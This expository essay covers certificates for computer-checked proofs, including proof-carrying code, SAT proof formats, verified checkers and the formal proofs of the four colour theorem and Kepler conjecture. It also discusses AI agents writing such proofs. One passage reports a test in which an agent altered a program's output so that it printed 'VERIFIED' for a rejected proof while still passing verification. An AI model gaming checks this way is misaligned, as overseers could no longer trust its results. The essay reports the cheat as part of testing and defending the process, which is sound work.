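The other bug was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on for tasks such as reserving memory. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved n + 24. If n is 2^64 − 1, the sum wraps round to 23, so the runtime reserved only 23 bytes but let the program read far more into them. Necula and Lee had accounted for this wrap-around in their rules thirty years earlier. Lean-zip's proofs couldn't catch it because they cover functions written in Lean, not the C++ code underneath. The Lean developers had a fix under review when the author published his findings.

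Necula and Lee's proofs were about the machine code itself, so the receiver didn't have to trust a compiler or a runtime. zkSecurity's *The Final Form of Software Development* describes a project that returns to this approach. AI agents write parts of the Ethereum Virtual Machine, which executes programs on the Ethereum blockchain, directly in RISC-V assembly language and prove them correct in Lean. One example adds two 256-bit numbers, a and b, in 30 instructions. Its specification requires that a + b replace b in memory and that a pointer move by 32 bytes, and the proof takes about 20 lines. Most people would find assembly language miserable to work in, but that doesn't seem to hinder the agents, and using it removes the compiler from the trusted base.

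That developer receives 200 to 600 changes a day and often approves them from his phone once the automatic checks pass. This is reasonable if he already knows and approves of the specifications, but it would be risky if the agents could also change them.

*Lean Squad* (Syme, 2026) automates even the choice of specification. Its agents study an existing program, decide what ought to be true of it, write that down in Lean and try to prove it. They produced more than 1,200 theorems about three programs and found real bugs in a drone autopilot, so the method is useful for finding errors. It gives a weaker guarantee than proof-carrying code, because the agents also chose what to prove. A person would have to read this large set of theorems to learn which failures it rules out.

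De Moura suggests a way to make specifications easier to write. The receiver, perhaps with a model's help, writes a slow program that is obviously right, and the supplier proves that its fast program always gives the same answers. This would work well for sorting, searching or compression, but it doesn't cover requirements beyond the answers. De Moura gives the example of encryption code whose running time depends on the secret key. Such code can return all the right answers and still reveal the key to someone who times it.

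### Requiring proofs of AI systems

*Provably Safe Systems*, a 2023 paper by the physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, proposed applying this approach to advanced AI. People would write the safety requirements, AI systems would find the proofs, and computers would run only code that came with a valid proof. Because it is hard to prove anything about a large neural network, they hoped that other AI systems could extract what it had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code. They argued that only proof could guarantee control over systems more capable than people, and that nobody would need to understand the proofs, because a simple program can check them.

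Critics mostly accept that checking would be easy, but they have doubts about the policy. Andrew Dickson argued in a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, that a proof applies to a mathematical model, and that we have no models of the physical world good enough to support strong guarantees about what an AI system will do there. For example, proving that a DNA synthesiser will never make anything dangerous would require a precise definition of "dangerous" and a way to work out what any given sequence does inside a human body, and no one has either.

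Even processors are hard to model. Necula and Lee left the Alpha's pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts out of their description because a complete one would have been extremely complex and hard to trust. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks that exploit such details. Many processors predict the result of a test and start the next instructions before the result is known. If the prediction is wrong, they undo the work but leave traces in the cache, from which an attacker can sometimes recover secret data. The repaired filter above reads at offset 72 only if the packet is long enough. The proof correctly establishes that the program never reaches this read with a short packet, but a modern processor might start the read before it has finished comparing the lengths.

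*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which Tegmark and Omohundro wrote with David Dalrymple and others, addressed some of these concerns a few months before Dickson's essay appeared. Its guarantee holds only relative to an explicit model of the world, which outsiders can inspect and criticise. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm instead of a certainty, and the model can allow for more possibilities than will occur, so that any errors are on the safe side.

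Another answer to the critics is to restrict what the system may do. For example, a DNA synthesiser could accept only sequences from an approved list. Proving that it follows the list is an ordinary software problem, at least if nobody tampers with it. But the machine would reject many harmless sequences, and biologists would still have to decide what goes on the list.

The critics seem right to me about open-ended goals such as "do no harm", which nobody has usably defined, let alone modelled well enough. The case for requiring proofs is stronger for narrow limits on what a system can send, run or change. Tegmark's own Beneficial AI Foundation has taken on a task of this narrower kind. According to Lean FRO (2026), the organisation behind Lean, the foundation and Lean FRO are working with the messaging service Signal to verify its protocol and the code that implements it.

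Overseers can write narrow policies for a model's everyday work too. Suppose a model prepares a company's payments. Nobody can define "good for the company", but the finance department can require that every payment match an approved invoice, that no invoice be paid twice and that the total stay within the budget. The model would have to give an invoice number for each payment. A short program could then list the conditions from the payments themselves, so that the model couldn't leave any out, and check each against the company's records. The program would still approve payment of a fraudulent invoice if a manager had approved the invoice.

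## SAT certificates, and the trade between proof length and checker simplicity

SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to satisfy a list of yes-or-no constraints. Engineers use them to find errors in chip designs, and mathematicians use them on problems with too many cases to check by hand. Solvers are complicated and sometimes give wrong answers, so since the early 2000s researchers have designed certificates that let a simpler program check each answer. Some certificates leave the checker almost nothing to work out, but they are several times as long as those that leave it a lot.

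A SAT problem consists of true-or-false variables and constraints called clauses. A clause joins literals (variables or their negations) with "or", so at least one of its literals must be true. In a staff roster, *a* might mean that Ann works on Monday and *b* that Bob does. The clause "*a* or *b*" requires at least one of them to work that day, and "not *a* or not *b*" means they can't both work.

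If a formula is satisfiable, the solver can output a satisfying assignment, and the checker can confirm it by going through the clauses once. A claim that a formula is unsatisfiable covers every possible assignment, and 100 variables have about 10^30 of them. Nobody knows a form of certificate for unsatisfiability that is always short, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

### A contradiction in two steps

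Philipp (2026), in *Zero-Trust Formal Methods*, explains certificates with four clauses that no assignment satisfies:

1. a or b
2. a or not b
3. not a or b
4. not a or not b

The proof uses unit propagation, the rule that if all but one of the literals in a clause are false, the remaining one must be true. Suppose a is false. Clause 1 then forces b to be true, which leaves clause 2 with no true literal. So a must be true, and the prover adds "a" as clause 5. Now clause 3 forces b to be true, which leaves clause 4 with no true literal. The prover records this contradiction by adding the empty clause, which has no literals, so nothing can satisfy it.

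Solvers can write this proof in either DRAT or LRAT format. Both number the variables (here a is 1 and b is 2) and end each list with a zero.

| Step | DRAT | LRAT |
|---|---|---|
| Add "a" | 1 0 | 5 1 0 1 2 0 |
| Add the empty clause | 0 | 6 0 5 3 4 0 |

The DRAT file contains only the new clauses. To check the first one, the checker assumes that a is false and looks through the formula for a clause with one literal left. It finds clause 1, concludes that b is true, and keeps looking until every literal in some clause is false. This is easy with four clauses, but *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* (Cruz-Filipe, Heule and colleagues, 2016) notes that a single step in a real proof may need thousands of such propagations.

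The first LRAT line numbers the new clause 5, states it, and lists clauses 1 and 2 as hints. Without searching, the checker looks up clause 1, confirms that only b is left, then looks up clause 2 and confirms that nothing is left. If the line listed clauses 1 and 3 instead, the checker would find that clause 3 is already true when a is false and reject the step. Like the oracle strings in proof-carrying code, hints can come from anyone, because a bad hint can only make a sound checker reject.

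### What hints cost and save

DRAT's designers wanted proofs to be as easy as possible to produce, so that solver developers would support the format, but the proofs were slow to check. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp, 2016) introduced GRIT, a forerunner of LRAT whose checking algorithm fits in 25 lines of Python. A faster version in C checked 280 proofs from SAT competitions in 14 minutes, while drat-trim, the standard DRAT checker, took about 30 hours on the same proofs without hints.

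Finding the hints still took a modified version of drat-trim about 78 hours. Total computation therefore didn't fall, but the search now ran in a program that nobody had to trust.

Having the solver write the hints takes less computation, since it already knows which clauses it used. Pollitt's *Efficient Certificate Checking* compares the options on one large Sudoku problem. "Trimming" here means removing steps that the final contradiction doesn't depend on. In the DRAT row, the trimming program also has to find the hints.

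| Certificate | Size | Solving | Trimming | Verified checking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 4,770 s | – | – | 4,770 s |
| DRAT | 21 GB | 4,801 s | 5,639 s | 812 s | 11,252 s |
| LRAT, untrimmed | 70 GB | 5,100 s | – | 3,819 s | 8,919 s |
| LRAT, trimmed | 70 GB | 5,100 s | 263 s | 900 s | 6,263 s |

The LRAT file is more than three times as large, but the whole process takes little more than half as long. Pollitt, Fleury and Biere (2023), in *Faster LRAT Checking than Solving with CaDiCaL*, found a similar time saving across all the problems from a competition. Producing and checking LRAT proofs added 30 per cent to the time of solving alone, compared with 180 per cent for the competition's usual DRAT procedure. Writing the hints slowed their solver, CaDiCaL, by only 5 per cent.

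### Checkers with their own proofs

Checkers can have bugs too. Philipp found that lrat-check, which comes with drat-trim, accepts an empty clause that has no hints. It will therefore accept a proof that "a or b" and "not a or b" can't both be satisfied, although setting b to true satisfies both. Drat-trim reads numbers with a leading zero in base eight, so it treats variable 010 as variable 8 and can find a contradiction between two clauses about different variables.

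A formally verified checker comes with a machine-checked proof that it never accepts a certificate for a satisfiable formula. Such a proof is much easier to write for a program that follows hints than for one that searches efficiently. *Efficient Certified RAT Verification* presented two verified LRAT checkers, one built with Coq and one with the theorem prover ACL2. Others have followed, including cake_lpr, whose guarantee extends to its machine code.

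Verified checkers used to be slow, but the best are now very fast. Szeider (2026), in *Streaming LRAT Certificates into Lean Theorems*, timed several programs on a 276-megabyte certificate. The unverified lrat-check took 2.8 seconds of processor time, cake_lpr took 8.3, and a verified checker by Lammich took 0.7, though it read a more compact version of the file.

Philipp had AI agents, mostly running Claude Opus 5.5, write new verified checkers. The agents wrote all the code and proofs, while a human reviewed only the specifications. On large proofs, their LRAT checker was as fast as the unverified lrat-trim when using one processor thread, and took 38 per cent of lrat-trim's time when using eight.

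Philipp also tested whether an agent could cheat the process. One agent changed the function that prints the verdict so that, when a certain setting was on, the program printed "VERIFIED" for a proof it had rejected. The altered program still passed verification because the correctness proof didn't cover the printed text. Philipp then froze the files that contain such functions, so any change to them raises an alarm.

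A correct checker can also accept a valid proof about the wrong problem. Sundance, a recent solver for program verification, ignored commands that withdraw an assumption. It could therefore derive a contradiction from an assumption the user had withdrawn. Philipp's checker accepted the proof because it was valid for the formula Sundance had solved. To prevent this, the checker has to read the user's original input instead of the solver's version. For mathematical problems, Szeider goes further by writing the translation into clauses in Lean and proving it correct.

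### Proofs that fill a data centre

The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether the whole numbers can be divided into two groups so that neither contains three numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. Heule, Kullmann and Marek (2016), in *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, showed that this is possible for numbers up to 7,824 but impossible up to 7,825. They used one variable per number, true if the number is in the first group and false if it is in the second. The triple 3, 4, 5 gives two clauses: "x3 or x4 or x5", so that the three aren't all in the second group, and "not x3 or not x4 or not x5", so that they aren't all in the first.

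A division of the numbers up to 7,824 takes a second to check. For 7,825, the three split the problem into a million cases and refuted each, which took two days on 800 processor cores. The DRAT proof came to almost 200 terabytes. Since few people could download that, they published a 68-gigabyte file that records only how they split the problem. A reader must run a solver for about 13,000 CPU hours to recreate the proof from this file, and then check it for another 16,000. Szeider reports that the link to the file was dead in August 2026.

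Later in 2016, Cruz-Filipe, Marques-Silva and Schneider-Kamp recreated the proof, which took up 175 terabytes. Adding hints brought it to 389 terabytes, and their verified checker accepted it using at most 67 megabytes of memory. Their check did not cover how Heule and colleagues had simplified the formula before solving it. The simplification relied partly on the two groups being interchangeable, which lets one put the number 2,520 in the first group without loss of generality. That placement doesn't follow from the clauses, and GRIT had no rule for it. LRAT does, and the ACL2 checker confirmed the simplification in under nine seconds.

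Schur number five is the largest n for which one can colour the numbers from 1 to n with five colours so that no solution of a + b = c is all one colour. With two colours, the largest n is 4, which Heule (2017) proves in *Schur Number Five* by what amounts to unit propagation. If 1 is red, then 2 must be blue because 1 + 1 = 2, so 4 must be red because 2 + 2 = 4, and 3 must be blue because 1 + 3 = 4. Then 5 can't be red because 1 + 4 = 5, or blue because 2 + 3 = 5.

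For five colours, Heule proved that the answer is 160. A colouring of the first 160 numbers had been known since 1994. Ruling out 161 took a proof of more than two petabytes, which Heule had to convert from DRAT to LRAT before a verified checker could read it. The only unverified part was the program that wrote the original clauses, about a dozen lines of C.

The largest of Szeider's five 2026 case studies concerns a van der Waerden number. Every colouring of the numbers from 1 to 312 in red and blue contains three evenly spaced red numbers or eighteen evenly spaced blue ones, and 312 is the smallest number for which this holds.

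| | Pythagorean triples | Schur number five | Van der Waerden number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving | 4 CPU years | 14 CPU years | 0.46 CPU years |
| Proof without hints | almost 200 TB | 0.88 PB, compressed | – |
| Proof with hints | 389 TB | 2.18 PB, compressed | 25.9 TB |
| Adding hints | 2.4 CPU years | 20.5 CPU years | done by the solver |
| Verified checking | 7.1 CPU years | 15.6 CPU years | 0.12 CPU years |

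For Schur number five, adding hints to the proof and checking it took about two and a half times as much computation as solving the problem, but the certificate meant that nobody had to trust the solver or the heuristics Heule had tuned for it. By 2026, faster checkers and solvers that write hints had made checking quicker than solving, and checking the van der Waerden proof took about a quarter of the solving time.

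Szeider's tool also checks the proof while the solver is writing it, so none of the 25.9 terabytes was stored on disk. But anyone who wants to check the result with other software has to solve the problem again.

A solution to a SAT problem remains easy to check, however large the problem is. *Schur Number Five* mentions a variant of its problem in which the numbers from 1 to n must be coloured so that no two different numbers have the same colour as their sum. Mathematicians had conjectured since the 1950s that five colours work only up to 196, but *FunSearch and Structured SAT Search for Weak Schur Partitions* (2026) gives a colouring up to 207. A short program can confirm the colouring by checking 10,609 sums.

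### Pigeons, and the power of a definition

Hints make a proof two or three times as long. The choice of rules can affect its length far more, as in proofs that ten pigeons don't fit into nine holes if each needs its own.

As a SAT problem, this has a variable p(i,j) for each pigeon i and hole j, which is true if pigeon i is in hole j. Ten clauses require every pigeon to be in some hole, and 405 clauses prevent any two from sharing one. Szeider's certificate for this problem is 63 megabytes.

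The proof's length comes from the problem and the proof method, not the solver. In 1985 Armin Haken proved that the shortest resolution proof that n + 1 pigeons can't fit into n holes, one per hole, grows exponentially with n. Resolution is the rule that takes "x or A" and "not x or B" and infers "A or B", as when it infers "a" from clauses 1 and 2 in the example above. Each unit-propagation step is shorthand for a series of resolutions, so using unit propagation doesn't avoid Haken's bound.

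Stephen Cook had already found a way round the problem in 1976, by letting the prover define new variables. Suppose that ten pigeons did fit into nine holes. Remove pigeon 10 and hole 9. If some pigeon was in hole 9, move it to the hole that pigeon 10 has just left. Now nine pigeons fit into eight holes. For pigeons 1 to 9 and holes 1 to 8, the new arrangement has the definition

q(i,j) = p(i,j) or (p(i,9) and p(10,j))

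In words, pigeon i is now in hole j if it was there before, or if it was in hole 9 and pigeon 10 was in hole j. A short argument shows that the q variables satisfy the pigeonhole clauses for nine pigeons and eight holes. For example, if pigeons 1 and 2 were now both in hole 3, then either both were there before, or one was there together with pigeon 10, or both were in hole 9. The original clauses forbid all three cases.

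The prover repeats this until two pigeons share one hole, which is a contradiction. For ten pigeons, that takes eight rounds and 240 definitions. For n pigeons, the number of steps grows roughly as n⁴, far more slowly than any exponential.

These definitions don't follow from the original clauses, which don't contain q. They are safe because one can always choose the value of a new variable to fit its definition. DRAT and LRAT permit them through a more general rule called RAT. Suppose the prover wants to add a clause C that contains the literal x. For every clause D that contains "not x", the checker uses unit propagation to confirm that the formula already implies the clause combining C with the rest of D. If all these checks succeed, adding C can't make a satisfiable formula unsatisfiable. Suppose an assignment satisfies the formula but not C. Switching x to true satisfies C, and can only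 make a clause false if that clause contains "not x". Each such clause D remains true, because the combined clause was true before the switch while every literal in C was false, so some literal in the rest of D was true and the switch didn't change it.

Heule and colleagues note that DRAT proofs are as short as proofs with Cook's definitions, up to a polynomial factor. But useful definitions are hard to find. Pollitt and colleagues observed in 2023 that none of the top competition solvers of the previous two years had used RAT steps. Cook's definition comes from understanding the problem, and AI models may be better at that than solvers.

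Letting the checker do arithmetic also shortens the proof. VeriPB, which Anders, Bogaerts and colleagues (2026) describe in *Documentation of VeriPB and CakePB for the SAT Competition 2026*, works with inequalities instead of clauses. Each of the ten pigeons occupies at least one hole, and each of the nine holes contains at most one pigeon. Adding these 19 inequalities gives the contradiction 10 ≤ 9.

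Kurt Gödel had announced a much more general result in 1936. Take a logical system for arithmetic and a stronger one that also covers sets of numbers. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, some theorems of the weaker system have a proof of some length k in the stronger one but no proof shorter than f(k) in the weaker one. One way to construct such a theorem is to formalize the sentence "This sentence has no proof in the weaker system with fewer than N symbols", where N is enormous but quick to write down, such as 10^(10^10). If such a proof existed, the weaker system would have proved something false. The stronger system can prove that this never happens, so it can prove the sentence in a few pages. The weaker system can also prove the sentence, by checking every possible proof with fewer than N symbols, but because the sentence is true, any proof of it in that system must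 have at least N symbols.

### What a richer set of rules adds to the checker

Every new rule needs an argument that it is sound and code that applies it correctly. For example, a checker reads only the clauses named in the hints to check an ordinary LRAT step, but for a RAT step it must find every clause in the current formula that contains "not x". The result therefore also depends on what the prover added or deleted earlier. Philipp's checker can test ordinary steps in parallel, but returns to checking in order when it reaches a RAT step.

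A rule can also be safe in one setting and unsafe in another. SMT solvers extend SAT to subjects such as arithmetic, where a variable may stand for a claim like "n > 3". The argument for RAT relies on switching x from false to true and leaving everything else unchanged, which may be impossible if x is tied to the value of n. Philipp's format for SMT proofs therefore leaves RAT out and allows only explicit definitions of new symbols. It needs many other rules, for arithmetic, equality and so on. Its Rust checker has 45,908 lines, proofs included, while the one for LRAT has 7,677.

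The prover can often use a rich format and leave an untrusted program to translate the proof into a plainer one. The 2026 SAT Competition required every solver in its main track to certify both "yes" and "no" answers, according to the organisers' page *Competition Tracks*. Entrants could choose between three proof formats. According to *Output Format*, the proof first goes to a program such as gratgen or VeriPB, which prepares it for a verified checker. If this program makes a mistake, the verified checker should reject the proof even if the original was correct, which is annoying but safe.

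Translation can fill in missing hints, which makes the file two or three times as large, but it can't remove the definitions from Cook's pigeonhole proof and keep it short, because Haken showed that no short proof exists without them. A plain format should therefore keep a rule for definitions, even if it drops most other conveniences.

Sometimes a proof is too long for the smallest trusted program available to check. An older Lean command, lrat_proof, turns each step of a certificate into a proof for Lean's kernel, and it ran out of memory on the 63-megabyte pigeonhole certificate. Szeider's tool instead uses a form of proof by computation, in which a verified checker runs as compiled code and Lean accepts the result. It checked the same file in about three seconds of processor time, but its users also have to trust Lean's compiler.

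Checking can also limit which solvers people use. SAtRes (2026), a research group in Karlsruhe, reports that its parallel solver Mallob won two tracks of the 2026 competition. A version that checks its proofs as it runs did markedly worse, perhaps partly because it also used a different underlying solver, but the group says this version gives extremely high confidence in every result. In July the group announced the first formally verified checker of this kind for solvers that run on many machines.

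### Hints and definitions in a model's reasoning

Suppose a hospital asks a model for next week's night roster, and the model answers that no roster can meet the rules. The hospital therefore has no roster to check. The model could write, "It follows that Ann can't work on Tuesday night", but an overseer would then have to search dozens of rules and earlier claims for the reason. If the model writes, "Ann can't work on Tuesday night, by rules 4 and 17 and claim 22", the overseer has to read only those three items.

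If those three items aren't enough, the overseer should send the step back rather than try to repair it. Repairing it would mean searching, which a weaker checker does badly, and the model can usually supply the missing reference with little work.

Definitions could help even more. The model might define a "covered night" as a shift by a nurse who is certified for the ward and had the previous day off. It could then show that the available nurses can provide at most 13 covered nights and that the ward needs 14. Without the definition, the model might have to rule out thousands of rosters one at a time.

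The overseer needs to check that the defined term is new. If the hospital's rules already used "covered night" in a looser sense, the model's definition would add a requirement and could rule out rosters the hospital allows. The same thing happens in SAT if a prover "defines" a variable that the formula already contains.

A wrong hint is harmless to a checking program, because the program tests every clause the hint names. But a human overseer, or a small model in that role, may see three precise references and assume that they support the claim. The results on SAT certificates don't measure how often that happens.

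References also let a program shorten a proof automatically. Lrat-trim starts from the final contradiction, follows the references backwards, and deletes every step it never reaches. Pollitt and colleagues found that this often cuts a proof to between a half and a third of its size. A model's chain of thought also contains abandoned attempts. If every claim cites the claims it depends on, a short program can remove any claim the conclusion doesn't depend on before anyone reads the argument.

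## The four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, proofs too long for referees

Journals normally publish a proof once referees have read it and are satisfied. This worked badly for the four colour theorem and the Kepler conjecture, whose proofs combine a long text with computer calculations. The four colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries differ. The Kepler conjecture states that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramids in which grocers stack oranges. Both theorems now have formal proofs.

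### Kempe's error

Francis Guthrie raised the four colour problem in 1852. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that mathematicians accepted for eleven years. Sipka's *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem* sets out the argument in modern terms.

Every map contains a country with at most five neighbours. Kempe removed such a country, X, coloured the rest of the map with four colours, and put X back. If its neighbours used three colours or fewer, X could take an unused colour. If they used all four, he freed one by recolouring. He picked two colours, say red and green, and swapped them throughout a whole connected group of red and green countries, now called a Kempe chain. The swap never causes a clash, because no country bordering the chain is red or green.

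Suppose X has four neighbours, A to D in order, coloured red, blue, green and yellow. If no red-green chain joins A to C, swapping the colours in A's chain turns A green and frees red for X. If such a chain exists, it forms a ring with X that separates B from D, so B's blue-yellow chain can't reach D. Swapping the colours in B's chain then turns B yellow and frees blue for X.

With five neighbours, the hard case has A to E coloured red, blue, yellow, green and blue, a red-yellow chain from A to C, and a red-green chain from A to D. Kempe made two swaps:

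1. The red-yellow chain cuts B off from D, so he swapped blue and green in B's chain, which turns B green.
2. The red-green chain cuts E off from C, so he swapped blue and yellow in E's chain, which turns E yellow.

Blue should now be free for X. Each swap is valid alone, but the red-yellow and red-green chains can cross at a red country, which allows B's chain and E's chain to touch. If a green country in B's chain borders a yellow one in E's, the two swaps turn both countries blue. Making the swaps one after the other doesn't help, because the first can break the chain that the second relies on. In 1890 Percy Heawood published a map on which this happens. He also used what remained of the argument to prove that five colours are always enough.

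Sipka suggests why nobody noticed the flaw in Kempe's proof sooner. Kempe's paper is almost all prose, and most of its 16 diagrams illustrate definitions. None shows the argument applied to a complicated map. A reader who had just confirmed that single colour swaps work would also find it natural to accept two at once.

### Appel and Haken's computer proof

Since Kempe's method failed for a single pentagon (a country with five neighbours), later mathematicians studied larger groups of countries, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if any four-colouring of the rest of the map extends to it, perhaps after some colour swaps. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because the smallest map that needed five colours would have to contain one of them, but such a map can't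 contain a reducible configuration.

*Wolfgang Haken and the Four-Color Problem* (Wilson, 2016) gives a small example of each part. In 1913 George Birkhoff showed that a diamond of four pentagons is reducible. The six countries around it have 31 essentially different colourings, of which 16 extend to the diamond directly and 15 after colour swaps. A configuration with 14 countries around it has 199,291 colourings to check.

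Mathematicians use a method called discharging to show that a set is unavoidable. Each country with k sides gets a charge of 6 − k. If three countries meet at every corner, Euler's formula makes the total charge 12. Suppose that a map has no country with fewer than five sides, and no pentagon next to a pentagon or a hexagon. Each pentagon has charge 1 and gives a fifth of it to each neighbour, all of which have at least seven sides. A heptagon starts at −1, so it would need six pentagons around it to rise above zero, but then two of those pentagons would be adjacent. Larger countries start too low to reach zero. No country ends with a positive charge, which is impossible because the total is still 12. So every such map whose countries all have at least five sides contains a pentagon next to a pentagon or a hexagon.

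Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken, at the University of Illinois, completed a proof of this kind in 1976. They used 487 rules for moving charge, worked through about 10,000 neighbourhoods by hand, and tested some 2,000 configurations with about 1,200 hours of computer time. Appel's daughter Laurel then read the 700 pages of detailed working and found about 800 mistakes, most of them typing errors. She corrected all but 50 herself, and those 50 took five days to repair. If she caught 95 per cent of the mistakes, about 40 would have remained.

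Some mathematicians disliked the proof because it didn't explain why the theorem is true. Ian Stewart wrote that the answer looked like "a kind of monstrous coincidence". Others suspected an error in the programs. One head of department refused to let Appel and Haken meet his graduate students.

The part done by hand proved harder to check than the part done by computer. In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to work through the proof and gave up after a week. They worried most about the discharging, which nobody had independently checked in full. They found it easier to construct their own proof. Published in 1997, it has 633 configurations and 32 discharging rules, and computers check both parts.

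### Gonthier's proof by reflection

Robertson and colleagues' proof still relied on custom programs written in C. Gonthier points out in *Formal Proof* that rerunning a program is weak evidence for its result, because a programmer's mistake produces the same wrong result every time. In 2000 he began to prove part of their code correct in Coq (now Rocq). He succeeded, but he couldn't be sure that he had properly stated what it meant for the code to be correct, so he formalised the whole theorem, finishing in 2005.

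A single configuration can involve 20 million cases, so a proof that wrote out every case would be enormous. Gonthier instead proved once that a program is correct and then had Coq's kernel run it, a technique called proof by reflection.

It works because Coq treats two statements as the same if calculation turns one into the other. Coq builds numbers by counting up from 0, with S(n) for the number after n, and one can define addition by two equations:

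- 0 + n = n
- S(m) + n = S(m + n)

To prove that 2 + 2 = 4, the user supplies a proof that 4 = 4, which follows from the rule that everything equals itself. The kernel has to decide whether this also proves 2 + 2 = 4, so it evaluates the left-hand side:

S(S(0)) + 2 → S(S(0) + 2) → S(S(0 + 2)) → S(S(2)), which is 4

The two statements match, and the kernel accepts. The proof itself contains none of the steps of the addition.

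Reflection also works for statements that aren't equations. Take the rules "0 is even" and "if n is even, then n + 2 is even". A proof that 1,000 is even has to apply the second rule 500 times. But we can write a program, check(n), that keeps subtracting 2 and returns "true" if it reaches exactly 0, and prove once that n is even whenever check(n) = true. The proof that 1,000 is even then takes two steps, citing this lemma and proving check(1,000) = true by having the kernel run the program and compare "true" with "true". The proof for 1,000,000 also takes two steps, though the kernel needs longer to run the program.

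Gonthier proved a lemma that if his program returns "true" for the description of a configuration, the configuration is reducible. The configuration with 20 million cases therefore has a two-step proof. Gonthier reports in *A computer-checked proof of the Four Colour Theorem* that Coq took an hour to check this proof and three days to check the whole theorem. Robertson and colleagues' programs had taken three hours on computers from ten years earlier.

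With this method, readers must also trust whatever runs the programs. Coq's programming language was deliberately small, without unbounded loops or machine arithmetic that can overflow. By 2008 Gonthier was using a faster evaluator that compiles programs before running them, which gives users more code to trust. Some recent Lean proofs also run compiled code. *Biplanar graphs with independence number two are 9-colorable* (2026) does so to check 3,275 refutations from a SAT solver, and it includes a table of what Lean has verified and what readers must trust.

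In return, people have very little to read. Gonthier counts about 30 lines that define maps and colourings and 200 that define the real numbers. A reader who accepts those and the statement of the theorem can rely on Coq to check the other 60,000 lines.

In *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations*, Inoue, Kawarabayashi and colleagues (2026) prove a stronger theorem that also gives a fast way to colour maps. They use more than 8,200 configurations and C++ programs that run for a couple of hours on 256 processor cores. They decided against a formal proof because it would need a formal account of C++ and its libraries. Gonthier avoided this problem by rewriting the programs in Coq's language, but their calculation is much larger than his.

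Inoue and colleagues expect people to read the proof and compare the code with a plainer description of it. They also asked Google's model Gemini to check their work, and warn that this guarantees nothing. A footnote prints a paragraph that Gemini suggested about its own role. According to that paragraph, the AI checks ensured that the software "flawlessly executes the deductive mathematics", but a model's account of how well it has checked something cannot replace a check.

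### Twelve referees for the Kepler conjecture

Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture in 1998. The conjecture is that no arrangement of equal balls is denser than the usual stack of oranges, which fills π/√18 of the space, or about 74 per cent. The proof reduces the problem to one ball and the balls close to it, and describes each arrangement that might be denser as a graph, a network of points and lines. One program lists all the graphs that meet certain conditions. A second rules them out one at a time, and a third proves the many inequalities the argument depends on.

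The *Annals of Mathematics* gave the proof of the Kepler conjecture to twelve referees. Hales (2024) writes in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* that the review dragged on for years, "until the referees became exhausted and quit". Much of it took place in a three-year seminar at Eötvös University, according to *A Revision of the Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*. *Mathematicians deliver formal proof of Kepler Conjecture* (2017) quotes Henry Cohn, a journal editor, as saying the referees found that the proof seemed to work, but they lacked the time and energy to verify everything.

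*A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* (Hales, Adams and colleagues, 2015) cites a fuller account of the review by Jeffrey Lagarias. The reviewers checked many specific claims in detail, found each one essentially correct, and came away with "a strong degree of conviction". The full proof appeared in 2006 without complete certification.

Sampling of this kind shows that an author is careful, but a proof can fail because of one step that nobody sampled. The published proof contained an error in its main estimate, the most technically difficult part of the text. Hales and five co-authors corrected it in 2010. The program that listed the graphs also had a bug, though the original run happened not to trigger it.

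### The Flyspeck project

Hales grew frustrated with the delay and in 2003 announced Flyspeck, a project to prove the conjecture formally. It finished in 2014, after about 20 work-years, and produced some 500,000 lines of proof scripts. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Hales (2026) contrasts Flyspeck with the far longer formal proofs that AI models now write in days.

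Flyspeck corrected hundreds of small errors, but it didn't verify the 1998 proof. Hales had rewritten the argument around a simpler way of dividing up space, which Christian Marchal introduced in 2007. This shortened the text at the cost of more computation. The formal proof has four parts:

| Part | Proof assistant | Size | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the argument | HOL Light | about 300 pages in ordinary prose | about 5 hours |
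| Ruling out the graphs | HOL Light | 43,078 linear programs | about 15 hours |
| Listing the graphs | Isabelle | 18,762 graphs | a few hours |
| Inequalities | HOL Light | more than 23,000, after division into smaller cases | about 5,000 processor-hours |

The proofs of the inequalities use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Suppose a program has to prove that x − arctan(x) is positive for every x from 1 to 2. Over that range arctan(x) lies between 0.78 and 1.11, so the difference lies between 1 − 1.11 = −0.11 and 2 − 0.78 = 1.22. This doesn't exclude negative values, so the program cuts the range in half. From 1 to 1.5 the difference is at least 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, and from 1.5 to 2 it is at least 1.5 − 1.11 = 0.39. Both lower bounds are positive, which completes the proof.

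Flyspeck's inequalities have up to six variables and need far more cuts, even with sharper estimates. An ordinary program, which nobody had to trust, first worked out where to cut. HOL Light then repeated the calculation, deriving the result of every addition and multiplication as a theorem. This took about 500 times as long as Hales's own program, which had needed about 10 hours. A second run at Radboud University took 9,370 processor-hours and gave the same results.

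### Joining parts from two proof assistants

Listing the graphs means going through about two billion of them. Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow did this in Isabelle, which can translate a statement into a program, run it, and accept the result as a theorem. HOL Light's kernel doesn't allow this, and no available tool could transfer the theorem. The Flyspeck team therefore translated the theorem's statement and its definitions into HOL Light by hand and added the statement as an assumption.

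Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project". If the HOL Light version had left out one of the conditions that a graph must meet, some qualifying graphs would be missing from the list, and the assumption that the list is complete would be false. HOL Light would still have proved that the Kepler conjecture follows from that assumption, but this would not establish the conjecture itself.

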